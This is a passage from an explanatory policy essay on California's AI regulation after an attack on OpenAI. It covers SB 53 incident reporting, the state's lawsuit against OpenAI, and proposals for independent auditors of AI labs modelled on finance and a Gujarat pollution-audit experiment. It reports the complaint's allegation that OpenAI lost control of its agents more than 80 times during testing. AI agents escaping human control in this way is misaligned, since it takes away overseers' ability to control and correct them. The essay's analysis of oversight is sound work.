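Late amendments limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so labs do not have to report many near misses, even though a near miss can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. Reports are also exempt from public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised totals in January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents labs have reported.

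The attack led OpenAI to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The company proposed requiring labs to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. Both proposals address weaknesses that the attack exposed, but OpenAI was already improving its own monitoring, so it might have to spend less than a rival to comply. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

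California's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This allegation, which no court has yet tested, is close to the argument that growth dilutes safety culture. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, withheld details from investigators, and admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

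The complaint's first page cites California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws. But the state first argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and careful monitoring. This supports the view that published promises have legal force, and suggests that some of that force comes from laws much older than SB 53.

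### Who checks the labs, and who pays?

An outside auditor could check whether a lab follows its framework before an accident or lawsuit raises the question. SB 53 requires labs to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require them to hire any. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information cannot replace audits, because many important details must stay confidential and take expertise to interpret.

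One proposal for auditing AI companies sets out four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge particular systems. At the second, which is the proposal's near-term goal for the leading labs, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company, including how it makes decisions about safety. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

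Brundage and colleagues accept that audits could themselves become a "checkbox exercise". To prevent this, they want auditors to choose their own methods and disclose their financial ties to labs. People would have to wait before moving between a lab and its auditor. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, and again after a major release or a serious incident. An audit's conclusions would expire once the conditions they were based on changed. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems or promote auditing, so they have an interest in demand for audits, but these precautions would also restrict auditors.

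Finance shows why auditors need supervision too. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been earning large consulting fees from the company. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline audit firms. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

An experiment in India gives stronger evidence that independence matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied nearly 500 factories in Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and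 had others recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI auditor's judgement would be much harder to recheck than a pollution reading, but labs could adopt random assignment and central payment fairly easily.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems. The other creates a register of auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

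The White House's deadline for labs to hire auditors falls two years before California's deadline to set up its register. Unless the arrangements change, the labs will presumably choose and pay those auditors themselves, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.
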